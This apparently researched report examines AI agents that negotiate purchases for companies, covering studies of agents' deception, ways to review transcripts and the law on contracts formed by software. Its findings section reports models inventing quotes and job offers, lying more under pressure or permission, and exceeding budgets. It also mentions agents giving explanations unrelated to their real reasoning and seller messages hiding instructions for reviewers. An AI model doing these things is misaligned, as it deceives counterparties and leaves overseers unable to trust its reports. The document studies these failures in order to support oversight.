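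Andon found no such deception by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, but *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 negotiated worse than its predecessor and sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that honesty leads to worse results. In *PieArena*, pairs of agents running Grok-4, which belongs to the xAI family with the low lie rates, created more joint value than pairs of trained students.

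Instructions can make deception more common. In a game about managing shared resources, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that 44% of agents' stated intentions didn't match their next action, rising to 65% when agents had permission to lie. Some mismatches may have been changes of plan. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that permission led agents to fabricate more, but not to win more often in single-turn bidding. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine leading models on professional tasks and found that pressure, incentives, opportunity and conflict all made deception more likely, even in models that were usually honest. If a reviewer finds an invented quote, the cause may therefore be a line in the mandate such as "get below $190 whatever it takes".

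### Why a satisfied manager is weak evidence

A price of $198 can result from good or mediocre bargaining. With the manager's limit at $220, the agent won 55% of the surplus if the seller's minimum was $180 and 88% if it was $195. The manager may be pleased either way because the price is below the limit. In Project Deal, participants barely noticed when a weaker model had represented them.

A reviewer can compare the agent's price with a benchmark, the simplest being a set of quotes from other suppliers on the same day. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compared AI agents with American stockbrokers, who have to seek the best available price. A purchasing agent could likewise save every quote it had when it accepted an offer, so that a reviewer could check whether it ignored a cheaper one.

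Exercises with known payoffs allow a more exact comparison. In a job-offer exercise in *PieArena*, 23 pairs of students achieved 87.4% of the greatest possible joint value on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96.0%, and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents achieved 75.4%. A company could run its own agent through such exercises before trusting it with purchases.

A company that makes enough real purchases can compare the current agent with an alternative by assigning each purchase to one of them at random. If prices for similar orders have a standard deviation of about $12 a chair, the company needs roughly 250 purchases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a $3 difference in average price.

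### Scoring agents against an equilibrium

Liang and Xu compared their agents with a game-theoretic equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy. Their version also requires each side to update its beliefs about the other consistently as offers arrive.

In Liang and Xu's experiment, a seller could make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. The two agents had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each extra round reduced the deal's value to each side by 10% to 60%, depending on the condition. Liang and Xu tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table shows the results when each model bargained with a copy of itself.

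| | LLM agents | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible surplus after delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Delay caused most of the loss, but only because Liang and Xu penalized it so heavily. They describe this measure as a stress test. Two extra rounds would cost the company buying chairs almost nothing, unless a person had to approve each offer.

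Other errors matter more for real purchases. Sellers who made the first offer usually proposed about 60 units, the average of the two levels of demand. In the equilibrium, the seller instead makes an offer that leads the buyer to reveal its demand. Most of the miscalculations that led to loss-making deals were made by buyers who agreed to pay more than they could expect to earn.

The agents also made poor use of a strong position. When delay hurt the seller much more than the buyer, the buyer's equilibrium share of the surplus was about 91%, but the LLM buyers got only 70.9%. When delay hurt the buyer more, the LLM buyers got 40.2%, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. A principal whose agent gave away this much would still see a profitable contract and probably not suspect anything.

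Several settings that a principal controls made a difference:

- **The model.** The strongest tier captured 98.9% of the possible surplus before delay and the weakest 91.0%. How the two sides divided it depended on the pairing. Against other providers' leading models, Gemini 3 Pro won 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller. A company should therefore test its agent against the models its suppliers are likely to use.
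- **Language.** Restricting agents to numeric offers reduced the rate of agreement slightly, to 96.4%, and helped buyers with some models but sellers with others.
- **Reasoning effort.** More reasoning by GPT-5.2 shortened the talks but didn't significantly change how the surplus was split.
- **Stated patience.** The principal can tell the agent that delay is more or less costly than it really is, which sometimes raised the principal's profit.

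Giving a model a false figure for the cost of delay improved its results in some cases but not others. When each round of delay really cost 10%, all nine models did best as sellers, on average, when told the true figure. As buyers, five of the nine did better when told that delay was costlier. When delay really cost 30%, seven of the nine did better as sellers if told that it cost only 10%. The experiment gave the other side the same figure, so part of the gain may depend on the counterparty believing a false claim about urgency, which a strict policy on tactics would forbid. Liang and Xu also picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, which tends to overstate the gain.

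The company can't calculate an equilibrium for the chair purchase because it doesn't know the seller's costs. This kind of benchmark is most useful for choosing a model and its settings. To judge individual purchases, the company still needs quotes and comparisons.

### Reviewing the transcripts

A review procedure could work like this:

1. **Record everything.** Software outside the agent saves every message, the time it was sent, the version of the mandate and model, and every offer the agent rejected, such as the $188 for later delivery.
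2. **Check factual claims.** The reviewer compares what the agent told the seller with the company's own records. If the agent mentioned a quote of $185, the quote should be on file.
3. **Select risky cases.** These include prices close to the limit, unusually fast acceptances, complaints from suppliers, mentions of rivals or deadlines, and talks that failed despite a reasonable offer.
4. **Add a random sample.** Rules for selecting risky cases find only the kinds of problem that someone anticipated.
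5. **Correct the cause.** The company changes the mandate, the model or a coded check, then runs the faulty negotiation again to see whether the change works.

The size of the random sample depends on how rare a fault the company wants to find. If a fault occurs in 1% of negotiations, a random transcript has a 99% chance of not containing it. The chance that *n* transcripts all miss it is 0.99 to the power *n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, this has to be no more than 0.05:

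n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The company therefore needs 299 transcripts. The table gives the number needed for other rates, along with reading times that assume 2,000 words per transcript and 250 words a minute.

| Share of negotiations with the fault | Transcripts needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 8 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 40 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 399 hours |

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who recognises 80% of them would need 373 transcripts to find a fault that occurs in 1% of negotiations. Even after a clean sample, the agent could still do a lot of harm, since a fault rate just under 1% could mean almost 100 bad deals in 10,000 purchases. The reviewer also has to restart the count whenever the company changes the model or the mandate, because the old transcripts may no longer represent how the agent behaves.

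### AI reviewers

Software can read every transcript, which makes rare faults much easier to find. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a fault, and that an AI reviewer flags 90 of these and 2% of the others. A person would then have to read 288 transcripts, 90 of which contain a fault. If the person instead read 299 transcripts chosen at random, it would take about as long and they would find around three with a fault. The random sample is still necessary, because it can reveal faults that the AI reviewer systematically misses.

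AI reviewers are most reliable when they extract facts. Liang and Xu had one model extract the final terms from each negotiation and a model from another provider repeat the work on a sample of 300. The two models agreed in every case on whether there was a deal. For the 276 deals that both confirmed, they agreed on every quantity and on all but one payment. The exception was one of the four contracts that gave a price per unit as the total. Two models can make the same mistake, but a person can use their disagreements to choose which negotiations to check.

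Judging honesty is harder. The judge in *Used Car Salesbots?* was given both sides' true limits, but a company knows only its own limit and the quotes it has received. Its AI reviewer can therefore detect many of its own agent's lies but usually can't tell whether the seller lied. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may also overlook the same problems, and hidden instructions in a seller's message could mislead both. The company should use a different model for the review, give it no power to send messages or spend money, and test it with transcripts that contain known faults.

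### The agent's own explanation

The manager could also ask the agent why it refused the $188 offer, but the agent may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. In one example from *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), a model wrote that misrepresenting competing job offers was unethical, then claimed to have an offer that didn't exist in a salary negotiation. In its private reasoning before that claim, the model mentioned getting the highest salary but didn't mention making up an offer.

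That is only one example, and an agent's private reasoning can still be informative. Liang and Xu used a language model to flag cases in which agents appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning selfishly in private. A reviewer can treat such text as a lead but shouldn't take innocent-looking reasoning as proof of good conduct.

Re-running the negotiation is a better test of an explanation. If the agent claims that it refused $188 because of the late delivery, the company can replay the same conversation 20 times with late delivery and 20 times with on-time delivery. If the agent refuses equally often both ways, delivery probably wasn't the reason. The company can also use these replays to check a corrected mandate, as Project Swap did when it re-ran its markets with different instructions.

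### What a review comes too late to fix

Reviewing a negotiation after it closes can improve only later negotiations. Suppose the company makes 50 purchases a week and reads its transcripts once a month. A mandate with the wrong cost for late delivery would affect about 200 purchases before anyone corrected it. If the company reviewed the first 20 purchases under every new mandate on the day they closed, it would find the error much sooner. But it would still have 20 contracts on the wrong terms, and any supplier that believed an invented quote would already have cut its price.

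## What does the law expect of the person or firm behind the agent?

A company usually can't escape a contract by arguing that only software read it. Every American state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. Ohio's version, in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, follows this rule. A contract for 200 chairs at $198 each would therefore bind the company even if the manager never opened it. Far fewer rules require the company to supervise its agent, and most of those cover only particular uses, such as hiring.

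### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law deals with people who make contracts for others. Suppose a company tells a human buyer to pay no more than $220 a chair, but the buyer agrees to $230. The buyer has no actual authority to pay that much, because the company never gave it. The contract may still bind the company through apparent authority, if the company's own conduct gave the seller good reason to think the buyer could agree to that price. Giving someone the title of purchasing manager can be enough, since a seller has no way of knowing about a private limit. The company can then claim its loss from the buyer.

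An agent in this legal sense is a person who agrees to act for someone else, owes them duties and can be sued. Software does not qualify, even if its developers call it an agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If the chair agent agrees to $230 against the company's instructions, the company has nobody to blame except perhaps the firm that supplied the software.

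Lawyers still borrow from the rules for human agents. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, argues that under European law an AI agent's acts bind its user only within the authority the user gave or the agent appeared to have, and that the user can refuse a contract that goes further. This is commentary, and it is hard to reconcile with Rida's own point that the software has no legal personality. A company that privately set its agent a $220 limit would often still be bound by a higher price, because the seller could rely on the agent's apparent authority.

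The result could change if the seller had been able to check the agent's authority. Rida describes how the European digital identity wallet could carry an attestation that an agent may spend up to, say, €100 for its user. A seller who had read it could hardly claim to believe that the agent was allowed to spend €150. But the seller would also learn how much the buyer might pay. To avoid this, the chair company could attest to a limit of $50,000 for the order and privately instruct the agent to stop at $44,000. The higher limit would protect the company against a disastrous contract without revealing its reservation value.

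### How the statutes assign the agent's acts

Electronic-contract statutes avoid the question of authority by attributing the software's output to a person. Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record counts as a person's if it resulted from that person's act, including an act through software.

Section 10 deals with errors, but it offers the company little help. Under Arizona's version (Arizona Legislature, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*), an individual can escape a mistake they made with someone else's electronic agent if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must not have benefited from the deal, and the parties can't waive this protection (Maine Legislature, *Title 10, §9410. Effect of change or error*). A self-employed seller who typed $19.80 instead of $198 could use this rule against the company. The company couldn't use it for its own agent's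 mistakes and would have to rely on the general law of mistake. It should therefore have the agent repeat the final terms to a human seller and ask for confirmation.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) is a more recent text from the United Nations body for international trade law, written with AI in mind and published with a guide for legislators. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in December 2024, but it has no force until a country enacts it. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes the system's actions to the person who uses it to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A surprising result is not by itself a reason to deny that attribution. To identify the person, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.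 The person doesn't need to have known what the system was doing.

Article 8 is an optional exception. The seller can't rely on an action by the company's agent if the company could not reasonably have expected the action and the seller knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. The table shows how both conditions apply to the chairs.

| What the agent agreed to | Could the company have expected it? | Should the seller have known it was unexpected? | Likely result |
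|---|---|---|---|
| $215, after conceding too quickly | Yes | No | The contract stands |
| $230, above a private limit of $220 | Disputable | No | The contract stands |
| $230, when the seller had seen the $220 limit | Disputable | Probably | Depends on the first condition |
| $1,980 instead of $198 | Probably not | Almost certainly | The seller can't rely on it |

The disputable cases depend on what a company ought to know about its own software. In experiments, language models have sometimes exceeded the budgets in their instructions, so a seller could argue that any company using one should expect this. The company could reply that it chose a model with a very low error rate, or that it had installed a coded limit that failed. Under the guide, a court would consider the nature of the deal, the habits of the trade and any information the company had about the system. Test records would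 help the company show that it had reason to expect better, but they could also reveal that it knew about the fault.

### Quoine v B2C2

A Singapore case shows how hard it is to apply the law of mistake when two programs make the contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using its own software. In April 2017, Quoine failed to update some of its systems properly, so the exchange stopped receiving outside market prices and ran short of orders. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price for such a situation of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The exchange's software then sold off assets of customers who had traded on credit, and it bought ether from B2C2 at about that price, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin.

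Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected this argument by four votes to one and held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended from the time he wrote the program until the trades occurred. He had not known that buyers would make this mistake and had not set the price to exploit one. The majority also considered the mistake to be about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contracts.

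The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Under Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law, what the other party should have known also matters, so the article might have led to a different result if it had applied.

The majority relied on both programs being deterministic, meaning they always produced the same output from the same input. An LLM agent may make offers that neither its developer nor the person who wrote the mandate considered. A court could examine the mandate instead of the program, but it would still have to decide whose knowledge counted. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on this but left the question to judges.

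### Moffatt v Air Canada

In Canada, an airline was held liable for its chatbot's false statement, although no bargaining took place. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for a family bereavement. It told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website stating that the discount was not available after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

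In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

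The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Still, its reasoning could also apply to a negotiation agent that invents a fact. If the chair agent falsely told the seller that the company would order another 500 chairs next year, the company could be liable even if nobody told the agent to say that.

In December 2025, Rida was still expecting the first cases on purchasing agents. Amazon had sued Perplexity in November 2025, claiming that Perplexity's Comet agent got into customers' accounts without proper permission and passed off its automated browsing as a person's. Perplexity disputes the claims. The case concerns an agent's access to a seller's website, so it may do little to settle whether an agent's bad bargain binds the buyer.

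### Contracts about future contracts

Two companies that deal regularly can set their own rules before their agents start negotiating. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose. The draft is part of a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute, a non-profit that proposes legal reforms. The institute has not approved the May 2026 working draft, and the project runs until March 2027.

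Under the draft, each company promises that its agent's settings match the limits in their agreement. Neither may challenge a contract solely because no person supervised the agent. The companies also choose a definition of "unexpected outcome", which can mean an action outside the agreed limits, an action that was not reasonable to expect, or a departure from the settings the agent's user chose.

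The last definition looks attractive to the company buying chairs, since it might release the company from a contract at $230. But a seller that couldn't see the buyer's settings would never know whether a contract was binding. The seller might refuse this definition or raise its prices to cover the risk.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner give four options for what happens after an unexpected outcome. Under one, the outcome doesn't bind the company whose agent produced it, and under another, the companies review the action together. The other two require the company to give prompt notice if it doesn't want to be bound. Under one of these, a company that stays silent loses its right to object. If notice is required, reviewing contracts soon after they close has legal value, because a manager who reads them once a month would probably miss the deadline.

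The options that require notice could also be unfair to sellers, because the company can keep a surprising deal that suits it and reject one that doesn't. If chair prices fell after an unexpected purchase, the company could cancel and buy elsewhere. A short deadline for notice would reduce this advantage.

### When oversight is a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires businesses that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

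The Act is law, but its high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit, and the second to AI in regulated products.

Annex III does not list buying office chairs, but it could cover negotiating pay because it includes systems intended for recruitment and for decisions that affect the terms of a work relationship. An employer's agent that bargains with an employee over a raise fits this description well. An agent that bargains for the employee fits less well because the employer still makes the decision. A company that repurposed a general purchasing agent to negotiate salaries could become the system's provider under Article 25 and take on a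 provider's duties.

Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve every offer. A stop button would do little to control an agent that finishes ten rounds before anyone looks at the screen. An employer could probably meet the requirement more convincingly by having a trained person approve the pay terms before they become binding.

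A separate duty comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

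A firm can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities require that person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's pay recommendation might count as a decision if managers nearly always follow it.

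The table gives likely answers for five negotiations, most of which courts have yet to consider.

| Negotiation | High-risk under the AI Act? | Does GDPR Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| One company buys chairs from another | No | No, because the agent decides nothing about an individual |
| An employer's agent sets an employee's pay | Probably | Probably, unless a person plays a real part |
| An employee's agent asks for a raise | Unclear | Probably not, because the employer decides |
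| A lender's agent sets loan terms from a credit assessment | Probably | Probably, unless a person plays a real part |
| A consumer's agent buys one chair | No | Probably not |

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It recommends limiting an agent's powers in advance and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. In the same month, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a report on agentic AI, which emphasises that organisations remain responsible for how their agents handle personal data. British law now allows more automated decisions than Article 22 does, but it keeps the right to human intervention.

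### Rules for consumers' agents

The European Law Institute has proposed much broader duties for agents that shop for consumers. Its members adopted these rules in April 2025 (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules are a proposal for legislators and are not binding.

The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarizes Article 6, on the consumer's control over purchases, as requiring a supplier to offer either a confirmation model or an objection model, or to let the consumer opt out entirely. Under a confirmation model, the agent would buy a chair only after the consumer approved it, which amounts to ratification. An objection model is more like giving the consumer a set period to veto the purchase.

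In the project's earlier slides, University of Reading's *Algorithmic Contracts ADM Readiness Consumer Law* (2023), consumers could set the agent's parameters, halt a contract, and suspend or disconnect the agent. Disconnecting the agent would prevent further purchases, but any contract it had already made would need a separate remedy.

One such remedy, Article 22 of the institute's rules (unrelated to Article 22 of the GDPR), limits the consumer's responsibility when the agent departs from reasonable expectations. Articles 12 and 15 cover conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about problematic sellers they learn of. A supplier would have a conflict of interest if, for instance, it earned commission from a furniture shop, because it would have a reason to steer its users there.

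At the institute's webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether the rules really treat the software as a tool, given their similarities to agency law. She also worried about fairness to sellers when a buyer's agent behaves unpredictably. A shop might pack and ship a chair before learning that the customer's agent had malfunctioned, an error the shop had no way to prevent.

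Consumers in the EU can already undo many such mistakes. Under the *Consumer Rights Directive (CRD)*, someone who buys goods online from a business can generally withdraw within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Since June 2026, businesses that sell through an online interface have also had to make it easy to withdraw through that interface. A consumer whose agent overpaid for a chair could return it for a refund, although they might have to pay for the return.

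The right doesn't cover goods made to the buyer's specifications or hotel bookings for particular dates, so a user whose agent negotiated a custom fabric could lose the right to return the chair. It also helps only people who notice the problem in time. DECO, a Portuguese consumer organisation, argues in its *Position Paper DFA* (2025) that consumers are too often unaware that an automated contract exists. The company buying 200 chairs doesn't have this right, because the directive protects only consumers.

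### Is liability enough?

If a bad contract binds the principal, the principal has a reason to choose a good agent, set careful limits and check the results. UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of the output of a system it uses in trade. This principle works reasonably well for a company that makes many purchases, because the company can compare prices across hundreds of deals and keeps the money it saves by finding a fault.

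Consumers have much less reason to check. Suppose a fault makes an agent pay $3 too much on one purchase in ten. The average loss is 30 cents a purchase, too little to justify a consumer spending five minutes checking each one. Over ten million purchases a year, though, the agent's users would lose $3 million. The provider could find the fault with one set of tests, but it has little reason to run them if its customers bear the loss and barely notice it, as in Project Deal.

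This is a strong argument for placing duties on providers, but the duties could be badly chosen. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official who spoke at the institute's webinar, warned that some of its rules may be too rigid and hold back innovation. Tang thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too heavily. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, argues that suitable consumer rules already exist and the problem is uneven enforcement. DECO, by contrast, wants explicit consent and other new protections for automated contracts. CERRE, a European research centre, takes a position between the two in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), recommending that the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act fill gaps in the existing rules while simplifying them. As of February 2026, the Commission's proposal for that law was due in the last quarter of the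 year.

Requiring consumers to confirm every purchase could easily lead to approval fatigue, and a provider could then blame the consumer for clicking "yes". Requiring providers to test the agent, disclose commissions and pay for losses from malfunctions would take less of the consumer's attention. These duties would cost more to enforce, and regulators would need a way to tell a malfunction from ordinary poor bargaining.

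Liability for bad contracts also doesn't protect the other side from the agent's tactics. If the chair agent invents a rival quote, the company gains from the lower price and faces consequences for the lie only if the seller discovers it and complains. Article 10 of the UNCITRAL model law prevents a company from using automation as an excuse for breaking the law, but someone still has to detect the breach.

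Small businesses fit neither position well. A café owner who buys ten chairs through an off-the-shelf agent may know no more about it than a consumer, and has no staff to check its work. Yet EU consumer law gives the owner no right to withdraw from the purchase, and the institute's rules for consumer contracts wouldn't cover it either.
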